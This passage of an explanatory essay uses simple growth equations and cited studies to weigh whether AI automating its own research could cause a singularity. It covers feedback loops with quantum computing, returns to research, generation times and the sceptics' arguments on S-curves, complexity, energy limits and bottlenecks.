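A small model shows how much these links would have to do. Let x be the state of AI and y the state of quantum computing, each measured by some index of performance. AI grows at its own rate a and quantum computing at its own rate q. In addition, quantum computing helps AI with strength b, and AI helps quantum computing with strength c:

dx/dt = a·x + b·y

dy/dt = c·x + q·y

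If both links exist, the two technologies eventually settle into a fixed ratio and grow at the same rate, r. Putting r·x and r·y on the left-hand sides gives (r − a)·x = b·y and (r − q)·y = c·x. Multiplying these together cancels x and y and leaves (r − a)(r − q) = b·c. The larger solution is the long-run rate:

r = (a + q)/2 + √( ((a − q)/2)² + b·c )

The formula depends on the strengths b and c only through their product. If either is zero, the formula gives the faster of the two original rates, however strong the other link is. The figures below are illustrative, because nobody has measured these strengths.

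| Case | a | q | b | c | Long-run rate of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No links | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Quantum computing helps AI | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.000 |
| AI helps quantum computing | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.05 | 1.000 |
| Each helps the other | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.014 |
| Each helps twice as much | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.053 |
| Equal rates, original links | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.100 |

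When each field helps the other, AI's growth rate rises from 1 to about 1.014. If the rates are per year, AI's doubling time falls from 8.3 months to 8.2. The gain is small because quantum computing grows much more slowly than AI in this example, so its help soon becomes small relative to AI's size. If the two grew equally fast on their own, the same links would raise the rate by a tenth. With quantum computing's own rate at 0.3, doubling AI's rate would require the strengths of the two links to multiply to 1.7. If the links were equally strong, each would need a strength of about 1.3, which is more than AI's own growth rate.

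Help in one direction still produces a one-time gain. Suppose AI and quantum computing both start at 1 and only quantum computing helps the other, with a strength of 0.2. AI ends up about 29% ahead of where it would have been, and that lead stays constant. The gain is worth about three months of progress. It could be valuable to the company that gets it, but it does not make progress accelerate.

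In *Technology networks*, Napolitano, Evangelou and colleagues (2017) analyse a model in which fields grow only with help from other fields. A field that receives help through a single one-way link grows linearly, and a chain of such links produces polynomial growth, which is slower than exponential. Growth becomes exponential only when the links form a closed loop. The loop can be any length, so AI could help quantum computing, quantum computing could help neural interfaces, and neural interfaces could help AI.

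AI can be part of a reinforcing loop only if quantum computing or neural interfaces help it in return. If neither does, they add nothing lasting to AI's growth. If both do, and AI helps both, all three technologies belong to the loop. If only quantum computing helps AI, interfaces can belong only by helping quantum computing, which is the least plausible of the six possible links between the technologies. If only interfaces help AI, quantum computing can still belong by helping interfaces. The ways AI could help the other two are the best explained, but they cannot create a loop on their own.

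Patents offer some evidence that technologies form loops. Napolitano and colleagues assigned the patents of about 500,000 firms to more than 3,000 regions in 39 countries. They linked one field to another when regions strong in the first tended to become strong in the second a year later, more often than in randomly generated networks. They found a core of fields linked in loops that grew between 1980 and 2011, and the fields in this core tended to appear in more patents. The core's membership changed over time and included combinations of distant fields. However, one field may regularly precede another in the same region without causing it, for instance if both depend on the same university.

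Two studies of American patents provide good evidence that technologies commonly help one another. Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, used more than 10 million patents from 1836 to 2017 to forecast how fast about 650 technologies would advance. Knowing the future pace of related fields, which a real forecaster would have to predict, improved the forecasts by 28% on average over a simpler model. Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini (2023), in *A new mapping of technological interdependence*, compared the texts of 6.5 million patents. They found that a sector's own innovation responds fairly quickly when neighbouring sectors become more innovative. Stronger links between sectors take longer to have an effect, but the effect lasts longer. The two studies provide little evidence about AI, quantum computing and neural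 interfaces in particular, and none about whether the help is strong enough to speed up AI.

The two-technology model also leaves out diminishing returns, and it can never produce more than exponential growth. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a network of research sectors where new ideas become harder to find, but progress in one sector helps research in others and higher output pays for more research. They find that growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the diminishing returns. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. This is a much stronger version of the convergence argument, but it relies on automated research and money, and would apply even in a world without quantum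 computers or brain implants.

### Change across more fields

An advocate of convergence can reply that it might matter because it spreads rapid change to fields that would otherwise move slowly, so the growth rate of the fastest technology is the wrong measure. The model supports this. When AI helps quantum computing and gets nothing back, AI's growth rate stays at 1.0, but quantum computing eventually grows at that rate too, instead of at 0.3. If both technologies start at a level of 1, quantum computing's level after ten years is about eighty times what it would have been alone.

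The oldest form of the argument was largely about practical benefits. Roco and Bainbridge hoped a shared set of tools would improve health, work and learning, and Groth described cascades that would bring new batteries and energy sources. ESPAS, the foresight network of the European Union's institutions, likewise expects the combination of AI and quantum technology to yield more accurate sensors, better interfaces for medicine or learning, and more powerful AI models. Of these predicted gains, only more powerful AI models could create a feedback loop, and the rest could happen without one.

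Rapid change across many fields could also bring about a singularity in the sense of a horizon. People may be able to keep up with one fast-changing field but not with twenty at once, even if none of the twenty changes any faster. But this requires only that AI help other fields, not that they help AI in return. Quantum computing and neural interfaces would be two of the many fields it helps.

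## The case that AI alone could set off the acceleration

Helping other fields does not speed up AI unless they help AI in return. Good's successors think AI can do without that help because it can learn to do AI research, and the feedback loop would then run within a single field.

Ord lists several forms this loop could take. An AI system could design better chips or better tools for making them. It could speed up its successor's training or make the successor more capable. It could adjust its own weights, the numbers in which a neural network stores what it has learned, or improve its harness, the ordinary software through which a model uses tools. Small versions of the loop have existed for several years. Researchers used AI to find better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks in 2016 and a more efficient way of multiplying matrices in 2022.

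*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some observers see such uses as the early stages of Good's loop, while others see ordinary tools, like spreadsheets replacing paper or modern programming languages replacing machine code. Programming languages form a loop too, since programmers have used old languages to build better ones for decades, but no runaway followed. So a loop alone is not enough, and a runaway also depends on how much each round adds and how long it takes.

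### The standard model

Let A be the ability of AI systems, and suppose that the speed at which it rises depends only on its present level:

dA/dt = k·A^r

The constant k sets the pace, and the exponent r determines what happens to the speed when A doubles. If r is 1, the speed doubles too and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the speed less than doubles, so the percentage growth rate falls as A rises. If r is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and A reaches infinity at a finite date. Starting from a level A₀, that date is

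t* = 1 / (k·(r − 1)·A₀^(r − 1))

To explain where r comes from, researchers usually borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how people find new ideas:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1 − β)

In this equation A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort and poor coordination. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers produce only 1.41 times as much progress. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.3 and the number of researchers stays the same, every doubling of A cuts the percentage growth rate by about a fifth. A fixed workforce therefore cannot sustain even exponential growth. Jones attributed past exponential growth to a growing population.

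AI changes the workforce. Suppose that AI systems do research as well as people, and let A now stand for their computational efficiency, meaning how much work they do with a given amount of computing. If C is the computing power that a company devotes to research, its workforce is L = C·A. When efficiency doubles, the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers. Putting C·A in place of L gives

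dA/dt = δ·(C·A)^λ·A^(1 − β) = δ·C^λ·A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays constant, δ·C^λ is constant too, and this is the original growth law with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth runs away if λ is larger than β, that is, if the benefit of extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of the problems. The substitution assumes that AI does all the research. While people still do part of it, doubling AI's efficiency less than doubles the workforce, so the loop is weaker.

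If λ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, then r is 1.2. Suppose also that A starts at 1 and k is 1 a year. Each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 19% because ideas become harder to find, but raises it by 41% because the workforce also doubles, for a net rise of 15%. The first doubling takes about 0.65 years and each later one takes 13% less time than the one before, so infinitely many fit into five years. The table compares this case with a fixed workforce and with exponential growth.

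| Years | Fixed workforce (r = 0.7) | Exponential (r = 1) | AI workforce (r = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 13.8 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 4.5 | 17.3 | 90.0 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 21.2 | 148.4 | infinite |

After one year the three columns are hard to tell apart, and most of the growth in the last column comes in the final twelve months. The date also depends heavily on r. With the same starting point, the date is ten years away if r is 1.1 and fifty years away if r is 1.02, and it never comes if r is exactly 1. Predicting the date therefore requires measuring the gap between λ and β to within a few hundredths.

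Measuring A by efficiency makes the model workable, but it narrows what an explosion would mean. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" because the model describes more and more artificial researchers and leaves out whether they get any smarter. Much recent progress in AI came from training on tasks with answers that a program can check, and unlimited copies of such a system might still do poorly at work that no program can grade. Other measures are also narrow. If a system's average time between mistakes rises to infinity, it has only become perfectly reliable at one kind of task. But AI systems could also spend their research time on becoming more intelligent, so Ord treats the model as something like a lower bound. Users of these equations expect the curve to stop fitting before A becomes infinite, but hope that it fits over a wide range of abilities first.

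### Estimates of the returns

Researchers rarely estimate λ and β separately. They usually estimate the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research and often also write as r. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, explain it by what happens when the number of researchers doubles. If software efficiency also doubles, the returns are 1, and if it quadruples, they are 2. Once AI does the research, each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, so one doubling leads to more than one further doubling when returns are above 1, which is exactly when λ is larger than β. The two versions of r, the exponent and the ratio, therefore cross 1 together but have different values. In the worked example, the exponent is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.67.

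Ho and Whitfill collected estimates of the returns for three areas of AI software, including computer vision, and concluded from the problems with those estimates that the debate needs experiments. AI companies acquired more researchers and more chips at the same time, so it is hard to tell from past data which of them produced the gains. An experiment could vary one and hold the other fixed. Figures on how much work AI agents already do inside the companies are also of little use for estimating λ or β, because they measure activity.

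Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated the returns to research effort from past growth in that effort and past gains in software. They then adjusted the result for shortages of computing power and for AI systems becoming smarter as well as more numerous. Their estimate of the returns runs from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and they put the probability that progress would accelerate, at least initially, after AI takes over the research at about 60%. Because this range includes both rapid slowdown and rapid acceleration, the 60% is more a judgement than a measurement.

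Their estimate of the initial jump depends less on whether returns are above or below 1. They expect full automation to make software progress 2 to 32 times faster than it was between 2020 and 2024, with a median of 8. If returns are below 1, the pace would fall from that higher level, but a year at the median speedup would still bring eight years of progress at the old pace.

A September 2026 working paper by Alan Chan and colleagues gives more optimistic values, with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, a ratio of about 1.39. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates what these values imply. If the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, each later one takes about 0.76 times as long as the one before. Nine doublings, a 512-fold gain, take seventeen months, and the whole infinite series takes nineteen.

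The value of λ is questionable. At 1.40, doubling research labour produces 2.6 times the progress, whereas Jones used λ to represent the waste that comes with larger teams and kept it at or below 1. A higher value could make sense if extra labour is also smarter labour, but the model then leaves out the drag from duplicated effort. The choice of λ affects the date even if the ratio of λ to β stays the same. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.36, the ratio is still 1.39, but the continuous formula puts the date nearly four years away instead of about seventeen months.

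In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three loops: better software, better chip technology and the production of more chips. Unlike the other two, the third needs no new ideas, because a factory can build more of the same chips, so β does not slow it down. But chip factories take years to build, so each round of that loop is long.

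Economists draw a similar contrast between automating production and automating research for the economy as a whole. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, conclude that fully automating production would by itself dramatically raise the growth rate, since machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone. They study economic output, which could lag far behind the ability of AI systems. Still, their result suggests that the case for "AI alone" is stronger if it includes robots and factories than if it means only software that rewrites itself in a data centre.

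Supporters of the software loop can answer that a little help from elsewhere may be enough. In the network model of Davidson and colleagues, only 5% automation outside software was needed to reach a singularity. They also found that bottlenecks, the tasks that AI still cannot do, do not overturn this result if those tasks are automated fast enough. The result depends heavily on that condition, because a task that resisted automation for ten years would hold up everything that depends on it, however quickly AI did the rest.

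### The time it takes to go round the loop

Improvement comes in steps in practice, though all the equations above treat it as continuous. A company has to design, train and deploy a model before that model can help with the next one. The time a feedback loop takes to complete one cycle is its generation time, and Ord showed in August 2026 that it determines whether infinite growth is possible.

Suppose that A starts at 1 and grows at the rate A² per year. In the continuous model it becomes infinite after exactly one year. If the gain instead arrives once a year, at the end of each round, every year adds A² to A, and the sequence is 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million. This growth is super-exponential, and its doubling time shrinks towards zero, but A is finite at every date because a finite number of rounds have each added a finite amount. The same holds for every r above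 1 as long as rounds have a fixed length. Growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite, the kind Kurzweil preferred, is therefore the normal result.

To reach infinity, a loop must go round infinitely many times before some date. Ord's theorem is that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the lengths of the rounds, T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, add up to a finite total while the gains add up to an infinite one. If the lengths add up to an infinite total, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date. A also stays below a ceiling, however many rounds there are, if the gains add up to a finite total.

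Very fast growth per round cannot make up for rounds that shorten slightly too slowly, or the reverse. Ord gives the example of a loop in which the nth round lasts 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. The total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, grows without limit, so A never becomes infinite. In his other example, the nth round lasts 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. Those rounds take about 101 years in total, after which A is infinite, even though each gain is smaller than the last.

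In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple case in which each round of improvement takes less time than the last. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years and AI systems take over the work that keeps it doubling. When chips become twice as fast, the AI systems running on them also work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. Successive doublings take two years, one year, six months, three months and so on, which add up to four years, at which point computing speed would be infinite.

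Moravec showed in 1999 and 2003 that the speed-up need not be exponential for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time. If machines of the nth generation are n² times as fast as those of the first, the rounds last 2 years, then 6 months, then less than 3 months, and infinitely many fit into 3.3 years. If they are only n times as fast, the rounds last 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on. A hundred rounds then take more than ten years, and the total grows without limit. The threshold is only slightly above a speed-up of n.

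Solomonoff's example leaves out both of Jones's drags, but the more immediate trouble lies in what it asks of the later rounds. The tenth doubling would have to take less than a day and a half and the twentieth about two minutes, including the design and manufacture of the chips. Now suppose that no round can take less than three months:

| Doubling | Length of the round | Time since the start | Computing speed |
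|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 |
| 2 | 1 year | 3 years | 4 |
| 3 | 6 months | 3 years 6 months | 8 |
| 4 | 3 months | 3 years 9 months | 16 |
| 5 | 3 months | 4 years | 32 |
| 9 | 3 months | 5 years | 512 |

After four years, when the original formula gives infinity, computing speed has doubled five times, a 32-fold increase. From then on, it grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 a year. The correction removes the infinity, but growth is still far faster than the old pace of one doubling every two years.

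The minimum time between generations depends on what is being improved. According to Ord, designing a successor to the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips would take decades, while developing a better way of pretraining a model, the long first stage of its training, takes months. An AI agent can redesign its own scaffold, the instructions and tools around the model, in seconds, but it would probably run out of improvements soon if the model inside stayed the same. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered a more promising case, in which each model speeds up the training of the next and the time between generations keeps falling, though they did not expect this to continue indefinitely.

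### How an explosion would level off

Ord thinks the generation time very likely has a floor, and he sketches how an explosion would then unfold. At first, people do the research and progress is exponential at a human pace. As AI takes over, the generation time falls towards machine timescales and the growth rate climbs, making growth super-exponential. Once the generation time reaches its floor, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, A approaches some ceiling, so the whole curve is a very steep S-curve.

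The sketch assumes that every round improves A by the same percentage. Li and colleagues worked out a case in which the percentage gain grows each round. They started from Jones's equation with AI labour and added a fixed delay before each improvement reaches the workforce. A fixed delay of any length prevents A from becoming infinite in finite time. But with a delay of three months and the values of λ and β from Chan and colleagues, A eventually squares itself about every 6.4 months. At that pace, A would go from 10 to 100 to 10,000 to 100 million in a little over nineteen months. To an observer, this would look much like singular growth, and it would hit a physical limit almost as soon.

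Many things could limit how far an intelligence explosion goes. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn new facts, and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead. Silicon chips may fall well short of what physics allows, and neural networks may not make the best possible use of a given amount of computing. Training data leave out much of what people know but never write down. Ord stresses that an explosion might stall far below the limits of intelligence, for instance because of some weakness in the AI system that started it. Different explosions could then end at different levels, and people who expect an all-knowing machine are assuming the highest level without argument.

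Companies could also deliberately slow an explosion by assigning part of their AI workforce to other tasks, such as safety research. In the model of Li and colleagues, diverting a constant share only delays the singularity. To make growth exponential instead, the share must rise as AI improves, from 47% when AI is ten times as capable as today to 85% when it is a thousand times as capable. Growth that never becomes infinite could still be dangerous. Ord points out that if automation merely made AI research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the growth curve, society would get a decade's worth of progress every year and have correspondingly less time to learn from each generation of systems.

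### A date with a wide margin

The standard model gives a single date for A to reach infinity, which suggests more certainty than anyone has. Li and colleagues replaced the smooth curve with improvements that arrive one at a time at random moments. Each improvement multiplies A by the same factor, and improvements arrive more often as A rises. Their model assumes that improvements are independent and never make things worse, and it leaves out shortages of computing power and data. Under these assumptions, A is certain to reach infinity at a finite but random date if λ is larger than β, and never reaches it otherwise.

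The size of a single improvement turns out to matter a great deal. Using the values of Chan and colleagues and a starting pace of one doubling every 4.5 months, Li and colleagues calculated the distribution of the date for four sizes:

| Each improvement multiplies A by | Average date of infinity | 90% range | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | practically none |
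| 1.1 | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| 2 | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| 10 | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

Many small improvements average out, so the date is nearly fixed. If progress depends on a few big breakthroughs, it could come within seven months or take almost five years. Nobody knows which row is closest to reality. Li and colleagues present the figures as illustrations of the mathematics, not as forecasts.

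The uncertainty stays the same relative to the time left, even as the date approaches. When each improvement doubles A, the average time left is always about 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. A government that needs twelve months to prepare a response and wants a 95% chance of finishing in time would have to begin while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. The illustration starts at 4.5 months, so even a government that began on the first day would have less than a 95% chance.

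The calculations above assume that λ and β are known, but one published estimate gives λ/β a 90% range of 0.73 to 2.09. Li and colleagues fitted a simple distribution to that range and found a 74% chance that the ratio is above 1. If it is, the median wait is about 17 months, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten. The average wait is infinite, because a ratio barely above 1 puts the date extremely far away, just as an r of 1.02 did in the worked example. Li and colleagues chose the distribution only to match the published range, so the 74% adds no evidence about the true ratio. The long tail depends less on that choice, since it appears whenever values just above 1 are plausible.

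They also asked how early an observer could tell an explosion from steady exponential growth. Their idealized observer knows the starting pace and exactly how strong the acceleration would be, sees every improvement as it arrives, and makes one decision with a 5% risk of error either way. If each improvement adds 1%, the observer needs 130 of them, which takes 6.6 months on average and leaves about ten months before the explosion reaches infinity. If each one doubles A, nine improvements are enough, but they take 17.3 months and leave less than two. If each one multiplies A by ten, the observer decides after about two years, with a little over a week left.

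Real observers see product releases, research papers and incomplete records, and they know neither the starting pace nor the strength of the acceleration. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of observations could rule it out. Rising growth rates would not prove that growth will become infinite at a finite date either. Ord gives the example of a measure of AI's ability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued, the measure would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would be finite at every date, though many would take it for the start of a hyperbola. Whether growth is singular depends on the whole future course of the loop, above all on how far the generation time can fall. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining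 and for later training on tasks with checkable answers.

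## The case against a singularity

Some sceptics doubt that progress will speed up at all. Others accept that it will, but deny that it can keep speeding up without limit. Even if they are right, an intelligence explosion that ended in a plateau would still be an enormous acceleration. Their objection also does little to weaken Kurzweil's case, because he wrote in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006) that he was comparing the singularity to the horizon of a black hole, not to a point of infinity.

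### Every technology levels off

The simplest objection comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI. They argue that improvement in any one area of technology has historically tended to speed up, then slow down and level off, following an S-curve instead of a hyperbola. This is an objection only to unlimited acceleration, because the early part of an S-curve is almost as steep as an exponential.

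The objection gives no date for the slowdown, and early data rarely supply one. If x is the level of a technology and K is its ceiling, logistic growth follows

dx/dt = g·x·(1 − x/K)

The percentage growth rate is therefore g·(1 − x/K). A technology at 1% of its ceiling still grows at 99% of its original rate, and one at 5% grows at 95% of it. Few measurements of technology are good enough to detect such a small fall. Yet a technology at 5% of its ceiling needs only about four more of its original doubling times to reach half the ceiling, where the growth rate is half its original value.

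Forecasters therefore have to guess the ceiling. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a physicist and Kurzweil's most persistent critic on this point, fitted an S-curve to early figures for internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population. Fisher and Severini put current use in the United States at about 92% and rising. Modis had called his number notional, and a share of the population has a natural maximum. Technology as a whole has none, and Fisher and Severini object that fitting an S-curve to it assumes the limit that the curve should explain.

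Kurzweil's reply, that a new S-curve replaces the old one, describes computing hardware well but is not a general law. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 until 2003, and no supersonic airliner replaced it. Passenger jets now cruise about as fast as they did in the 1960s. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* criticises him for picking technologies that fit his law and leaving out the others, a criticism that applies to cases like this one. AI depends heavily on computing, which favours Kurzweil's argument, but a successor technology has to be worth its cost as well as technically possible.

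### The complexity brake

In 2011, Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that the singularity was not near. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that researchers could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, by copying a brain, or by building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought that none of these would happen by 2045, because every advance in understanding the mind uncovers further complexity, an effect they called the complexity brake. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as writing that understanding the brain's neural structure "is getting harder as we learn more".

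Scanning and copying a brain would not solve the problem, in their view. Their analogy, repeated in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, is that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not let programmers simulate its flight, because they would also need to know how the parts work together.

Unlike the S-curve objection, the complexity brake is an argument against acceleration itself, at least in the study of minds. But Allen and Greaves conceded that a singularity "might one day occur", according to *Existential risk from AI*, a collection of summaries.

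Kurzweil answers that the brain's initial design is much simpler than the finished brain. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he estimates that describing the brain's connections would take a million times as much information as the genome contains. The genome cannot list them, so it specifies processes that begin with considerable randomness and then organise themselves as a person encounters the world. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) reports his estimate that the genome's 800 million bytes compress to about 50 million. It also notes that he and his critic, the biologist PZ Myers, agree that nobody could work out the brain's design from the genome alone.

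Kurzweil's figure of 50 million bytes limits how long the instructions for growing a brain can be, but not how hard the brain is to understand. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet players have spent centuries working out their consequences. His reply weakens the claim that the brain is endlessly complex but leaves most of the complexity brake argument intact.

Lincoln Cannon, a writer on technology and religion, gave a different reply within days of the article. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) argued that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand. He had in mind brain scanning, the approach the bird analogy was meant to answer, but his general point has held up well. Engineers built today's AI from scratch. They choose a network's structure and training data, and training then sets the weights without anyone knowing what most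 of them do.

AI has advanced quickly without a detailed theory of the brain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff wrote their code themselves until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write whole files. Even critics of the singularity now acknowledge AI's abilities. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, accept that AI "vastly exceeds us at some tasks", though they add that it is hopeless at others that any child can do. Allen and Greaves may still be right about neuroscience, but they were wrong to expect the same obstacle to hold back AI research.

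A more general version of the brake applies to designing any intelligence, whether or not it resembles a brain. Gwern, an essayist on AI, quotes the novelist and technologist Ramez Naam, who supposes that the difficulty rises with the square of the target intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design one only 70% as intelligent as itself. Naam gets this figure because doubling the designer's ability raises what it can design by the square root of two, or 1.41, which is about 70% of 2.

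The calculation leaves out the fact that the team, with an ability of 1, has already built a machine with an ability of 2. Given the same amount of time, a designer twice as able should therefore reach 2 × 1.41, or 2.83. Later machines would reach 3.36, 3.67 and so on, approaching 4. Naam's own assumption thus rules out an unlimited explosion but still allows a considerable one, up to a ceiling of four times the original team's ability.

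Diminishing returns also do not rule out the one-time jump in speed that Davidson and Houlden expect from full automation. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a calculation from the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, in which returns of 0.7 still allow 3.5 years of progress in the first year without more computing power.

### Ceilings on computation, energy and experiment

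Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot and later a brain researcher, argued that a self-improving computer would eventually run into limits on how big and how fast computers can be. It would reach the same point as ordinary progress, only a little sooner, so there would be no singularity. Energy is one such limit. People use about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth receives roughly 170,000 terawatts of sunlight. If AI used as much energy as the whole world does now and its demand doubled every year, it would need all of that sunlight after about thirteen years. More efficient chips could delay this, but not forever.

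Hawkins's argument that progress has a ceiling counts against unlimited acceleration but gives little reason to doubt rapid acceleration. The ceiling matters to people only if progress comes near it, and reaching it in three years instead of fifty would leave institutions much less time to adjust.

In *Appendix L*, the historian Michael Bess tried to show that Kurzweil's own numbers are absurd. He starts from Kurzweil's claim that the achievements of the twentieth century would fit into twenty years at the pace of 2000. The process would then double in fourteen years, double again in seven, and so on. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028.

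But exponential growth does not produce intervals that keep halving. Kurzweil's fourteen and seven years were estimates of how long it would take to match the twentieth century's progress once and then again. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, as he assumes, the successive intervals are about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. They shrink more and more slowly, and their total grows without limit, so progress is finite at every date. Bess's broader point, that exponential growth cannot last in practice, is sound.

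The economist John Quiggin links the effects of progress to demand. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) republishes his 2005 review of Kurzweil because its passage on Moore's law and the elasticity of demand seemed relevant again. Elasticity measures how much more of something people buy when its price falls. If computing takes 5% of all spending and becomes 40% more productive each year, it adds about two percentage points to annual economic growth. If people buy twice as much computing whenever the price halves, its share of spending stays at 5%. If they buy only 1.5 times as much, spending on it falls by a quarter each time, and after five halvings its share is little more than 1%. Further improvements in computing then add little to growth.

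This would limit economic acceleration without limiting technical progress. So far AI does not seem to fit the pessimistic case, because AI companies have bought far more computing power as it has become cheaper. That could change if their customers ran out of profitable uses for it, which depends on the whole economy rather than on chips.

Experiments also limit how fast progress can go. In a July 2026 keynote that appears in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan notes that developing a medical treatment often requires clinical trials with thousands of people over 10 to 15 years. More computing power can't shorten a patient's five-year follow-up. AI could help choose better treatments to test, so that more trials succeed, but each new treatment would still need its own trial.

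### The slowest step

Medical trials are an example of a general rule: a process speeds up only as far as its slowest part allows. Suppose that a process takes one unit of time, and that AI makes a share p of it s times faster without changing the rest. The unchanged part still takes 1 − p, and the faster part takes p/s. The whole process therefore runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

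Speeding up part of a process has a limited effect, because the rest still takes as long as before. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the argument in 1967 to show the limits of adding more processors. If AI does 90% of the work 100 times faster, the whole process takes 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 of the original time, so it runs about 9.2 times as fast. Even if that 90% took no time, the whole process would run only ten times as fast.

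| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share is 10 times faster | That share is 100 times faster | That share takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | no limit |

Software is the best current example. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work to begin with. The rest is deciding what to build, testing, integrating, maintaining and taking responsibility for the result. Even instant coding would therefore make the job only 1.5 times as fast. He adds that the other parts are arguably growing as coding shrinks. If they grew by half, they would use up all the time AI had saved, though engineers might produce better or more ambitious software.

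The bottleneck argument limits acceleration only while AI can't do some part of the work, and the obvious reply is that AI will take over that part too. Automation brings the largest gains as the automated share approaches 100%. If AI makes the automated work 100 times faster, raising that share from 90% to 99% raises the overall speed-up from about 9 times to about 50. Adding AI workers or making them faster helps much less if the share stays at 90%, where even a thousandfold speed-up of the automated work gives only 9.9 times overall. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) forecasts that the effective workforce of each leading AI company will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, most of them AI systems. That growth would transform AI research only if the AI systems could do nearly all of the work.

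Clark (2026) writes in *Automating AI Research* that people are living in the time when AI research will become automated from end to end, which he calls a "reluctant view." He puts the chance at 60% or more that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, in a passage that akiranin (2026) quotes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?*

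The case against a singularity depends on whether the last tasks will be harder to automate than the earlier ones. They may be, because companies naturally automate the easiest work first. Narayanan argues that AI is much better at tasks whose results someone can check. He thinks self-improvement could greatly raise a model's speed and efficiency because these are easy to measure. Choosing a promising research direction is much harder to check. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay from March 2026, likewise accepts that AI tools are abruptly changing engineering and research, but expects losses along the way to prevent a fast takeoff. These are reasons to expect the automated share to rise more slowly as it approaches 100%, though they do not identify any task that AI could never do.

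Fisher and Severini describe the same contest for technology as a whole. If bottlenecks multiply faster than the innovations that break them, progress stagnates. If the two keep pace, growth is steady. A singularity requires each innovation to make the next easier, which happens only if innovations outpace bottlenecks. Fisher and Severini cite evidence from economists that ideas are getting harder to find. This suggests that bottlenecks are outpacing innovations, but the evidence comes from research done by people, and the dispute is about what happens when AI does the research.

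### AI as normal technology

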